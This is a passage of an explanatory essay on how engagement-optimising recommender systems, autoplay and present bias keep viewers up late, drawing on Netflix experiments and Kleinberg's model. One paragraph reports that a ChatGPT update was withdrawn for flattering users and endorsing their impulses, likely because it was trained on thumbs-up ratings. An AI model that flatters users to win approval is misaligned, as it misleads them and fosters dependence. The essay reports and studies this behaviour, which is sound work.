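The formula has no term for how tired the viewer will be the next day. If it subtracted 5 times the probability of a bad morning, and that probability were 0.8 for the cliffhanger and zero for the talk, the cliffhanger's score would fall to 2.21, just below the talk's. This arithmetic is simple, but predicting the bad morning is difficult. A model learns to predict likes from millions of recorded likes, and an ordinary viewing log has no record of how people felt the next morning.

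The full formula also subtracts points for the probability that an item comes from a fake account, is low-quality news or is clickbait, and Thorburn and colleagues stress that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". YouTube reduces recommendations of videos that come close to breaking its rules, X gives negative weights to predicted blocks and reports, and platforms use surveys to collect opinions that viewing data would miss. But most of these additions guard against bad material or items the user dislikes. The drama comes from a real studio, is not clickbait, and is a show the viewer likes, so every penalty in the full formula would be close to zero for it and the order of the two videos would stay the same.

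### What the hour can stand for

The calculation assumes a fixed prediction that the viewer will watch the drama for half an hour. In practice, that prediction may depend on the time of day, which both YouTube and Netflix use. One of YouTube's information sheets lists it with location and language as a "context signal".

The rest is inference. Imagine that at 7 pm people watch the talk for 14 minutes on average and the drama for 20. At 11:30 pm they watch the talk for 10 minutes and the drama for 30, because tired people lose patience with the talk but can't bring themselves to stop the drama. A model that has the hour as an input can learn to favour the drama more strongly late at night. It doesn't need information about tiredness, because the hour stands in for it, much as a postcode can stand in for income. If the model doesn't have the hour, three episodes watched in a row might also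 indicate tiredness.

This explanation is plausible, but the companies' public descriptions do not show what their models have learned from the time of day. If tired people tend to give up on long dramas, the same model would learn to offer them something short or soothing. The late audience also includes more people on holiday or on night shifts, so longer viewing at 11:30 might just reflect who is awake. Some of the recorded minutes may come from people who have fallen asleep in front of the television. A company could test the explanation by hiding the hour from its model for a random group of users and comparing how much they and other users watch after midnight.

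### What two months of improvements did at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence on how better prediction affects viewing. All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project. Their experiment compared two groups among 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start. The other had the normal service, which engineers kept improving with changes such as new training methods and new weights on plays, viewing time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of about two months of routine engineering.

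The improvements raised days with at least one play by 0.21%, hours viewed by 0.37%, and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. For someone who watches two hours a night, 0.37% is about 27 seconds, which would make little difference to anyone's sleep. But the change can be larger than average for a few people, and the gains add up. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to the standard algorithm of ten years ago would reduce days with a play by 4%. Two months of work produced about a twentieth of that, so further improvements still seem possible.

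The experiment also does not measure the effect of having recommendations at all, because both groups had them. According to the paper, recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to some 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. Lukoff and colleagues cite a figure of more than 70% of watch time for YouTube.

It is unclear whether the additional viewing was good for users. Those with the improved system gave 0.57% more positive ratings and found 1.3% more titles they stuck with for at least half an hour, but both outcomes fell slightly as a share of everything they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to start some titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these suited them less well. They also found that the more titles people played, the less well the later ones matched their taste. After accounting for this, the researchers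 could not tell whether the improved system had made the match better or worse.

Aridor and colleagues take the rise in engagement as a sign that the recommendations had improved, reasoning that people play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. But in their mathematical model, engagement can also rise when users end up worse off. A title has a true utility, U, but the user decides using U + b, where b is a bonus the title gets from being recommended. Doing anything else has a utility of zero. Suppose that at 10:30 an episode has a U of −1 for a viewer, because the lost sleep outweighs the pleasure, and that b is 2. Her decision utility is +1, so she watches, even though she would be better off doing something else. Aridor and colleagues interpret b as the effort that a recommendation saves her in searching, and to the extent that it is, the bonus may be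 a real benefit. The experiment counted plays and hours, which cannot separate saved effort from temptation, and did not measure sleep or regret.

### Why companies want the extra hour

Advertising is the most direct motive, since a longer session has room for more advertisements. In 2012, YouTube told video makers that more time spent on their videos meant more revenue for them. It also said that, with 4 billion hours of viewing a month, it was still well behind television, which the average household watched for several hours a day.

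A subscription service mainly needs the viewer to renew. Renewals are too infrequent to give a ranking system feedback on every offer, so Netflix trains its system on signals such as plays and thumbs, which stand in for long-term retention. This usually makes sense, because a member who never watches anything will probably cancel. The bedtime viewer, however, may cancel because she watches too much, if she starts to blame the service for her tired mornings. A company that cared only about renewals would then have a reason to let her stop watching. But the system records her two completed episodes by half past midnight, and if she cancels in March, it is hard to trace that back to a late night in November.

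In April 2017, an analyst asked Reed Hastings, then the chief executive of Netflix, whether Amazon's spending on programmes made him nervous. According to the transcript of Netflix's *NFLX Q1 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Hastings said that the market was too vast for it to matter much. He explained that when people get addicted to a show they stay up late, so "we're competing with sleep on the margin". NPR's *Netflix CEO Reed Hastings Defines Its Competition* (2017) reported this as a statement that sleep was the company's real rival.

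Hastings made the remark while reassuring investors that Netflix could grow without taking viewers from HBO or losing them to Amazon. It shows that the head of a company that sold no advertising counted late-night hours as part of its market, but it is not evidence that engineers set out to keep anyone awake. He also said on the call that Netflix tracked median viewing in each country, for members at different stages of their subscription, and was pleased to see it growing.

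### Chatbots and the user's approval

Chatbot companies face a similar problem when they train on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely contributed, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A few months later the company said it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent but did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits can also reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became surer that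 they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

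## Why people keep watching when they meant to stop

A ranking system can choose the next episode, but the viewer still has to let it play. She may plan at 8 pm to be in bed by 10:30, then at 10:30 prefer watching another episode to sleeping. By then she has learned nothing new about her alarm or how much sleep she needs, and the next episode looks no better than she expected.

### Present bias in numbers

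Economists often attribute such reversals to present bias. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates it with an unpleasant job. On 1 February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of it on 1 April than eight on 15 April. But when 1 April comes, most people put it off and accept the extra hour.

In their model, a person adds up the pleasures and costs she expects, but multiplies everything that isn't immediate by a number, β, between 0 and 1:

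Value = (pleasure minus cost now) + β × (pleasure minus cost later)

The bias is stronger when β is smaller. The full version also discounts each further period at a constant rate, but this extra discounting makes little difference over a single night.

Suppose an episode is worth 4 to the viewer in pleasure tonight and −6 in tiredness tomorrow, while going to bed is worth 0. Suppose also that her β is 0.6.

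| When she considers it | Calculation | Value of the episode | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pm, when pleasure and cost are both still to come | 0.6 × (4 − 6) | −1.2 | Plans to sleep |
| 10:30 pm, when the pleasure is immediate | 4 − 0.6 × 6 | 0.4 | Watches |

Ordinary impatience would not produce this pattern. A viewer who always counted tonight's pleasure in full and tomorrow's tiredness at 60% of its size would also get 0.4 at 8 pm, so she would plan to watch and then do so.

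With these numbers, the viewer breaks her plan for any episode worth between 3.6 and 6. If it is worth less than 3.6, she turns it off, and if it is worth more than 6, she plans to watch it in the first place. If a recommender system finds her an episode worth 4 instead of 3, she gets a better programme but loses a night's sleep.

The β of 0.6 is only an illustration, and it makes her more biased than average. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86). At 0.75, the episode has a net value of 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 at 10:30, so she goes to bed. An episode would have to be worth more than 4.5 to keep her up. However, they also found that the bias is stronger for things people consume than for work they have to do, and television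 is something people consume.

The example also assumes that 10:30 counts as "later" when she makes her plan at 8 pm. If "now" covered the whole evening, she would have planned to watch. In *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of this research, Ericson and Laibson (2018) regard it as settled that people depart from constant discounting, but think the question of which model is best is still open.

The arithmetic also doesn't show that her 8 pm valuation is the correct one. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it natural to judge by how a person would want to behave in future if she considered it in advance, but they admit that such judgements are problematic in principle.

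### People who see it coming

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they don't foresee these reversals and sophisticated if they do. A naive viewer sees no danger in starting an episode at 9:30 because she is sure she will turn off the television when it ends. A sophisticated viewer knows she will want another at 10:30, so she might read a book instead, or set a timer to turn off the television. The timer is a commitment device, a restriction she places on her own later choices, and only someone who expects to change her mind has a reason to want one.

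Without such a device, foresight can make matters worse. Suppose the viewer has one episode of a series left and will watch it on one evening this week. The episode would be worth 4 to her on Wednesday, 6 on Thursday and 9 on Friday, when she has no alarm to worry about. Watching has no downsides in this example, and β is still 0.6.

A naive viewer compares 4 on Wednesday with 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for Friday, and waits. On Thursday she compares 6 with 5.4, gives in and watches a day early. A sophisticated viewer knows on Wednesday that she will give in on Thursday. Waiting is worth only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to her, less than the 4 she gets by watching now, so she watches on Wednesday and ends up with the worst of the three evenings. People reason similarly when they tell themselves that they will only stay up tomorrow anyway.

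Foresight helps with an unpleasant task, because a person who knows she will keep putting it off has a reason to do it now.

Most people probably fall somewhere between the two types. In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, Avery, Giuntella and Jiao (2019) gave activity trackers to 319 students at Oxford and Pittsburgh for eight weeks. For three of those weeks, students in the incentive group set their own targets for bedtime and hours of sleep, and earned money for each weeknight they met both. In all, 63% took up some form of commitment, for example by choosing a more demanding target or a contract that was plainly worse for them financially. Students with stronger present bias were more likely to do this, as the theory predicts, but many were overconfident about how often they would meet their targets. The 2022 version of the paper calls their preferences "partially sophisticated".

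Some students may have chosen strict targets because they thought the researchers would approve. Avery and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen with commitment contracts. The overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because people find out every morning how the night went, and a student of twenty has had thousands of chances to learn her own sleep habits.

### Habit, wanting and tiredness

A viewer may keep watching out of habit, without weighing the next episode against sleep. A habit is a learned link between a situation and an action. If she has ended every evening for a year with two more episodes, the sofa and the closing music may be enough to keep her there. In the present-bias explanation, she does weigh the episode against sleep, but gives too much weight to the immediate pleasure of watching. A dull week of the series would help to tell the two explanations apart, because a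 habit can continue for a while after the pleasure has gone, while present bias requires some pleasure to exaggerate.

Among the students who complied with the sleep experiment, screen time after 8 pm fell by 48% during the paid weeks and was still about 28% below its starting level afterwards. If present bias alone had kept them up, their screen time should have returned to its starting level once the payments stopped. Avery and colleagues consider the lasting improvement in sleep consistent with habit formation. Students may also have discovered that they liked feeling rested, and those who complied were probably more ready to change than the others.

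Another possibility is that the viewer wants the next episode without liking it much. Neuroscientists use "wanting" for the pull of a reward and "liking" for the pleasure of having it. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review, drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced people's reports of wanting more of a food or drug but did not reduce how much they said they liked it. If this is the viewer's problem, she will press play and then find that she isn't enjoying herself, whereas in the present-bias example she does get the pleasure of 4. Someone could check by asking her, in the middle of the second episode, whether she is enjoying it.

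It is doubtful how far this research applies to an ordinary evening of television. The same review warns that splits between wanting and liking often involve artificial interference with the dopamine system or conditions such as addiction. *Beyond physical isolation*, a 2026 review of digital media and social isolation, reports that there is still little direct evidence that everyday digital content reliably triggers particular patterns of dopamine release. So the common claim that apps keep people hooked with "dopamine hits" goes beyond what researchers have observed.

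Questionnaires offer weaker but more relevant evidence. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, a study of social networking, people who reacted more strongly to the apps' logos reported more wanting but not significantly more liking. They also checked the apps more often but did not spend more time on them. Liking predicted time spent better than wanting did, and the two together explained only about 7% of the differences between people. This suggests wanting has more to do with opening an app than with staying on it. The pattern of wanting without liking does not fit the bedtime viewer very well, because she likes her series and has trouble leaving it.

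Tiredness may also make it harder for her to carry out a plan. Kroese and colleagues point out that people have to decide to go to bed when they are likely to have little mental energy left. Before she can sleep, the viewer has to get up, lock the door and brush her teeth, and small chores feel bigger at the end of the day. This may be why she stays up even though tiredness should make bed more attractive, and *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* notes that people rate sleeping above average for enjoyment.

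If tiredness is why a viewer keeps watching after she meant to stop, she should find it easier to stop on a Sunday afternoon, when she has to leave for dinner at six, than at 10:30 on a weeknight, even if she has just as much to lose by staying. If the cause is a fixed present bias, with a β of 0.6 (she gives later consequences 60% of the weight of immediate ones), stopping should be equally hard at both times.

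### Is staying up always a failure of self-control?

The term "bedtime procrastination" describes what a viewer does when she stays up watching, but not why she does it. *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* adds to the usual definition the requirement that she know the delay will have bad consequences. Even when she knows this, habit, tiredness or present bias could each keep her up.

Kroese and colleagues, who introduced the concept of bedtime procrastination, linked it to weak self-regulation. They surveyed 177 people online, excluding night workers and people with sleep disorders. Those who reported more bedtime procrastination scored lower on a combined measure of self-control, conscientiousness and similar traits (a correlation of −0.52) and higher on general procrastination (0.60). These are strong relationships for a survey of this kind. But each person answered all the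 questions in a single 20-minute questionnaire, and someone who thinks of herself as undisciplined may rate herself poorly on every measure.

"Procrastination" usually means putting off something unpleasant. O'Donoghue and Rabin would classify watching an episode at bedtime as the opposite mistake, doing something pleasant too soon, for which they coined the word "preproperation". The viewer may be making both mistakes at once, since she is also putting off brushing her teeth.

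Suh questions whether self-control is always the problem. Some people stay up deliberately to get free time after a day spent on work or children, which popular articles call "revenge bedtime procrastination". Others get absorbed in something and don't notice the time. In a study by Kok and colleagues that Suh discusses, college students went to bed later than they intended on 54% of nights. The most common reason was losing track of time (32.6%), followed by wanting "me" time (20%).

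A student who loses track of time isn't thinking about her plan to stop, so she hasn't decided against it. One who keeps watching because she wants an hour to herself may have thought carefully about it, and may even be right to continue if she has no other free hour. Suh holds that most people who delay bedtime do so deliberately, knowing the consequences but discounting them when they decide. This is close to present bias, and it is hard to reconcile with losing track of time being the most common reason.

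Research on binge-watching also suggests that people are often looking for relief. In *Impulsivity and Difficulties in Emotional Regulation as Predictors of Binge-Watching Behaviours*, the wish to escape predicted problematic viewing more strongly than difficulty controlling impulses did. For *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users, and 15 mentioned negative moods, most commonly boredom or exhaustion, when explaining why they opened the service. If a viewer is watching to forget a bad day at work, turning off the television will get her to bed but will not improve her mood.

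### How design removes stopping points

A stopping point is a moment when continuing requires a decision, and the most obvious one is the end of an episode. In interviews by Schaffner and colleagues, 16 of the 20 users said they typically watched until the episode or film ended, and most waited until then to decide whether to watch more. Viewers therefore have the best chance of stopping as planned in the few seconds after an episode.

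When autoplay is on, Netflix shows a button for the next episode as the credits approach, and starts the episode if the viewer does nothing for five seconds. With autoplay off, the next episode doesn't start until the viewer presses the button. Brennan Schaffner, a computer scientist who led the interview study, told UChicago News in *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay* that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to revisit their original intentions.

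The small effort of reaching for the remote can change what the viewer in the earlier example does. At 10:30 the episode was worth 0.4 more to her than going to bed. Suppose that needing the remote lowers the value of an option by 0.5. With autoplay off, she needs the remote to continue, so the episode is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and she stops. With autoplay on, she needs the remote to stop, so stopping is worth −0.5 and she keeps watching, even though the episode and her tiredness are the same. She would keep watching an episode worth 6 with or without autoplay, so the setting matters most when she is close to undecided.

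One interviewee said they usually let the next episode play because they were too "lazy" to pick up the remote. Half of the interviewees liked autoplay because it saved them that effort, particularly when they had a show on in the background. The other half complained that autoplay made it too easy to watch more than they wanted.

Effort matters less for someone who has lost track of time. When the screen goes silent, she notices that an hour has gone by and has to decide whether to watch for another.

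With infinite scroll, a social media feed loads more posts as the user moves down it, so she never reaches the end. Unlike with autoplay, she has to do something each time, but a swipe takes so little effort that it hardly calls for a decision. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to restore a stopping point. For seven days, 72 Android users in the US had an app that, after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling on TikTok, Instagram or four other services, covered the screen with a suggestion to take a break. They could dismiss it with one tap.

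After the message appeared, participants scrolled for another 3 minutes and 31 seconds on average. The times ranged from zero to 67 minutes, and a few very long sessions pulled the average up. Every participant received the message, so the study cannot show how much longer they would have scrolled without it. Sleepier people resented the interruption less but did not stop any sooner. They may have agreed that it was time for bed and kept scrolling anyway.

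Notifications start sessions that the user had not planned. A viewer who turns off the television at 10:30 may get a notification about another series on her phone at 10:45. One YouTube user told Lukoff and colleagues that notifications dictated the next 20 to 30 minutes, but another valued them because they made it unnecessary to keep checking for new videos.

### Turning off autoplay on Netflix

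Many critics have argued that autoplay makes people watch more. But Schaffner and other researchers at the University of Chicago appear to have been the first to measure its effect on a subscription streaming service, in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024).

The researchers recruited adults in the US who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned off autoplay. Of the 1,203 people who filled in a screening survey, 262 qualified. The researchers invited 92 of them and were left with 76 after some dropped out and two were found to have misreported how long they had held their accounts. They randomly assigned 38 people to turn autoplay off and 38 to leave it on. A browser extension checked the setting, which applied to all of a person's devices, including the television.

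The study lasted 10 to 17 days, though more than 90% of participants finished within 12. All participants then used their legal right to request their data from Netflix and gave their viewing records to the researchers. The records also covered the six months before the study, which served as a baseline. In those months, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions averaging 56 minutes, and series made up 86% of their viewing time.

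To make the periods comparable, the researchers divided the six months into stretches as long as each person's time in the study. They measured how much each group had changed from its own past, then calculated the difference between the groups.

| Measure | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between items in a session | 24.4 seconds longer |
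| Time between sessions | No significant change |

The 21 minutes in the first result is the difference between two increases, not a drop from people's earlier viewing. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix more, but it rose less in the group that turned autoplay off.

The result for session length is easier to interpret, because sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and became shorter in the other group. The extra pauses are far too brief to account for the missing 17 minutes, so people must have stopped earlier. They also started their next session no sooner than before, so there is no sign that they made up for it later.

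Each group had only 38 people, so a few heavy viewers could have affected the averages considerably. The baseline periods also overlapped, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of separate periods would. The participants were paid volunteers who knew which setting they had, and ten days is too short to show whether people adjust to pressing the button. The researchers also excluded everyone who had ever turned off autoplay, which left out many of the people who dislike it most.

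The records show what Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Six participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep. With autoplay on, episodes can run for hours after a person falls asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may be time when participants were sleeping. The experiment did not measure bedtimes or what people did with the time they saved.

The study also does not show whether the extra viewing was unwanted. Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to keep it off, and 13% were undecided. They gave these answers without knowing the results.

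Those who wanted autoplay back mostly mentioned convenience. One did not want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote, and another was confident of being able to stop at any time, even halfway through an episode. These are reasonable grounds, and for such people the longer sessions may be no loss. But some just wanted what they were used to, so not all of them had weighed the benefits against the harm. In the earlier survey, all participants had autoplay on, but 62% said they did not like programmes to play automatically.

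One participant who preferred autoplay off had begun counting episodes because each one now meant going to the remote. Another said that if a programme ended during the cleaning, they often didn't play the next one. With autoplay off, both again had a stopping point, and they used it. The experiment is better evidence for giving viewers an easy choice about autoplay than for any claim about what most of them would choose.

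### Which features make people feel in control

Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 US users of YouTube's mobile app to name three things that made them feel most in control of their time there and three that made them feel least in control. The users mentioned specific features 467 times. The table shows the features mentioned at least 15 times.

| Feature | Mentions | Share saying "less in control" |
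|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions to channels | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Viewing history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Play and pause controls | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

Recommendations came up most often, and people disliked them for opposite reasons. All 42 comments about irrelevant suggestions described a loss of control, because users had to scroll past things they did not want. Comments about relevant suggestions split almost evenly between people who were glad that YouTube's suggestions matched their taste and people who found them so good that it was hard to stop watching, including one who kept watching church videos at night. More accurate predictions would reduce irrelevant suggestions but could make it even harder to stop watching the relevant ones.

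More surprisingly, nobody said that playlists reduced their control, even though a YouTube playlist, like autoplay, plays one video after another without asking. The user chooses a playlist's videos in advance, and the list comes to an end, which some described as a good place to stop. So people seem to object less to automatic playing than to having someone else decide what comes next and when it ends. The bedtime viewer could make a one-episode playlist at 8 pm, while she still intends to go to bed.

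The survey measured how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had. In 28 answers, users credited their own willpower for feeling in control, but in only one did a user blame a lack of willpower for feeling out of control. Lukoff and colleagues suspect a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for their restraint and blame the app for their lapses.

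The Netflix participants may have had a similar blind spot. Nearly all of them felt in control of their viewing time, yet changing one setting shortened their sessions by about 15 minutes. Most people interviewed for *Exploring experiences of binge-watching and perceived addictiveness among binge-watchers* described their current viewing as controllable and saw uncontrollable viewing in their own past or in other people. One participant suspected that their girlfriend was addicted because she would watch for seven hours at a time.

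## What happens when an algorithm optimises for an inconsistent chooser

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when a service treats every long session as a success. They compared platforms to a party host refilling a bowl of chips.

### Two decision-makers in one viewer

The model divides a user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts only to the current item. The forward-looking one considers the whole session, including what the impulsive one is likely to do, and decides whether to open the service.

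Suppose the viewer watches ten-minute videos in the evening. Four numbers describe her session.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value | What an average video is worth to her while she still wants to watch |
| W | Outside value | What she would get from spending the same ten minutes on something else, such as sleep |
| q | Span | The probability, after each video, that she still wants more |
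| p | Moreishness | The probability that a video makes her continue on impulse |

If a video triggers the impulse, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her forward-looking self decides, and she leaves if she has had enough. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, but each still takes ten minutes she could have used for something else.

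Her session therefore has two parts. In the first part she still wants to watch. She watches one video for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the average length of this part is:

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

Impulse makes no difference here, because she would have continued anyway. She gains v from each video and loses W, for a net gain of v − W.

The second part starts when she has had enough. She watches one unwanted video with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on. The average number of unwanted videos is:

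p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

Each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts together gives the two main formulas of the model:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means how much better off the user is than if she had spent the time on something else. If it would be negative, she doesn't open the service.

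### Why the platform sees only improvement

Let W be 1, v be 3 and q be 0.8. The viewer then wants five videos on average and gains 2 from each, so her utility would be 10 if she never acted on impulse. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses videos that are more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
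| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | None, because she quits | 0 | 0 |

If she starts at 9:40, she finishes at 10:30 on an average night when p is 0, and at midnight when p is 0.9.

The platform can observe session length but not utility. Suppose it tests each change by showing the old selection to some users and the new one to others. Every increase in p up to 10/11 passes the test, and the gains in session length grow as p rises. Going from 0 to 0.5 adds one video to the average session, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. A small increase beyond 10/11 makes the viewer quit altogether, just after her longest sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

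Better videos could have lengthened the average session by the same amount. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 8/9, the average also grows from five videos to nine, but she wants all nine and her utility is 18, compared with 6 when moreishness causes the increase. A platform that knows only the average session length can't tell which change it has made.

A company could get some warning by looking at many users, because they differ in how much else they have to do. Someone with a W of 2 quits once p passes 5/7, or about 0.71, long before the viewer does. The people with the most to lose by staying up leave first, while the sessions of those who remain keep getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people visit as well as how long they stay. A company that tracked only average time per active user would see that figure keep rising as people left.

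### When engagement is a good guide

Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, since gripping videos are often more enjoyable. Suppose a video's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. The viewer is then best off when p is about 0.55. She watches 6.2 videos on average and gets a utility of 11.5, compared with 10 from videos with no pull. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.94, when she watches nearly 20 videos and is no better off than if she had stayed away.

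Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user in only two ways. The most engaging content is either more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

This second problem doesn't involve impulse. With p at 0, videos with a v of 3 and a q of 0.8 give a session of five videos and a utility of 10, while videos with a v of 1.5 and a q of 0.9 give ten videos and a utility of 5. A drama that stretches five episodes of plot over ten might have this effect. The viewer wants to see every episode, so more self-control would not help her, but she would have been better off with the shorter version.

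They also prove that maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀. Then the user loses at most:

2β × T + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

T is the average session length with the content that is best for her. If v₀ is 3, T is 5, β is 0.1 and α is 0.05, she loses at most about 1.2 out of a utility of roughly 10. If α is 0.9, the formula gives a maximum loss of about 29, more than she has to lose, so it guarantees nothing. A library of recorded lectures might meet both conditions, but a general video service with everything from concerts to clickbait probably meets neither.

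In an extension of the model, the user chooses from several thumbnails, any of which may trigger an impulse. If each of ten thumbnails independently has a 10% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one impulse is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. More options give the forward-looking self better videos to choose from but make it less likely that this self will make the choice. The number of options that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that this does not always hold, because a user who is wary of getting drawn in may leave sooner when there are more options.

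Autoplay raises p without changing the videos. This is consistent with the Netflix experiment, in which turning autoplay off shortened sessions. But in the model, a lower p removes only unwanted viewing, so participants should have welcomed the change, and about half planned to turn autoplay back on. They may have valued the convenience more, or having to reach for the remote may also have ended some viewing they wanted, an effect the model leaves out.

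### Mistaken inference and bad incentives

Like the host with the chips, the platform in this model means well but misreads behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes the platform's task as inferring a mental state, such as what someone wants, from data that record only behaviour, and compares this to sonar. A submarine commander needs the physics of sound in water to turn echo times into distances. Similarly, more viewing data will help a platform predict viewing, but to infer what viewers want, it also needs a theory of how wanting leads to watching.

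One example is a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has been buying only small bags to limit the problem, but the pantry detects the empty bags and orders bigger ones. Something similar could happen to a viewer who sticks to half-hour comedies late at night because they finish early. If she also finishes every hour-long drama she starts, a service that maximises viewing time will offer her dramas.

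There is some evidence that this happens on real platforms, although it concerns prejudice rather than sleep. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit which found that Facebook's main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of other ethnic or religious groups. This affected Black friends of white users and white friends of Black users in the United States, and Muslim friends of Hindu users in India. The difference remained after the auditors accounted for how interested users were in the posts. When asked, users valued both sets of friends' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

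An algorithm trained on quick, automatic choices can reproduce tendencies that its users would reject. But part of the gap may come from the survey, because people have an obvious reason to tell researchers they value all their friends equally.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) stress in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the technology is not at fault, since modern algorithms are sophisticated and accurate. An algorithm that perfectly predicted the viewer would watch until midnight would still recommend the videos that kept her up.

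Suppose a platform knows v, q and p exactly and cares only about the time people spend on it. In the first example it would choose a p of 10/11, which is also what the well-meaning platform chooses by mistake. The viewer sees the same videos for the same length of time, so nobody could tell from her sessions which kind of platform she was using. If both platforms learned her utility, only the well-meaning one would change its choice, going back to a p of 0.

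Motives are hard to separate in real cases too. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched from clicks to watch time while it was trying to make advertising work on a large scale, so the change may have served both users and revenue.

The profit motive can also protect users, because a company loses money when they leave. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, model a platform that must balance immediate revenue against user satisfaction, which affects whether users return. They call the difficulty of winning back a lapsed user "friction". More friction usually lowers the platform's revenue, but it can also lead the platform to offer more satisfying content, because losing a user costs it more. They suggest that apps with push notifications have less friction. If so, a notification that brings back a viewer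 who had given up late nights also gives the company less financial reason to avoid annoying her in the first place.

This protection is limited. In the first example, the risk of losing the viewer stops the company from raising p above 10/11, but by then it has already taken all the benefit she was getting.

Bad incentives can lead an algorithm to harm even a user with perfect self-control. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) studies a fully rational user who wants information to help her make a decision and can leave whenever she likes. Suppose she is choosing between two series, with a payoff of 1 for picking the right one and −1 for the wrong one, and waiting reduces her payoff by 2 per unit of time. In the paper's worked example, the best service for her gives advice that is right 73% of the time and takes 0.11 units to arrive on average, for an expected net payoff of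 0.24.

A platform that earns money from a user's attention would rather give her advice that is right 92% of the time but takes 0.40 units. That advice is worth only 0.02 to her, but it is still better than guessing, so she waits for it. By making the advice even slower and more accurate, the platform can reduce her benefit to zero. This result requires the platform to control everything she learns. Hébert and Zhong show that she can keep some of the benefit if the platform has fewer kinds of information to choose from. The result also applies better to someone looking for information than to someone watching a drama for pleasure.

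Competition between companies may not help users. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, define a more addictive service as one that is less worth joining but harder to put down once joined. Competition makes it easier for a user to do without a bad service, which pushes companies to make their services less addictive. But it also gives each company a reason to make its service more addictive, to take attention from rivals. The second effect is stronger when attention is scarce, because the companies are competing for a fixed number of minutes.

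In the same model, companies that earn money only from a price that doesn't depend on use have no reason to make their services addictive, although under some conditions users still do better with free services. So a subscription service should have little reason to keep the viewer awake, but it can still make the well-meaning platform's mistake if it trains its recommendations on viewing data.

### Which option she chooses

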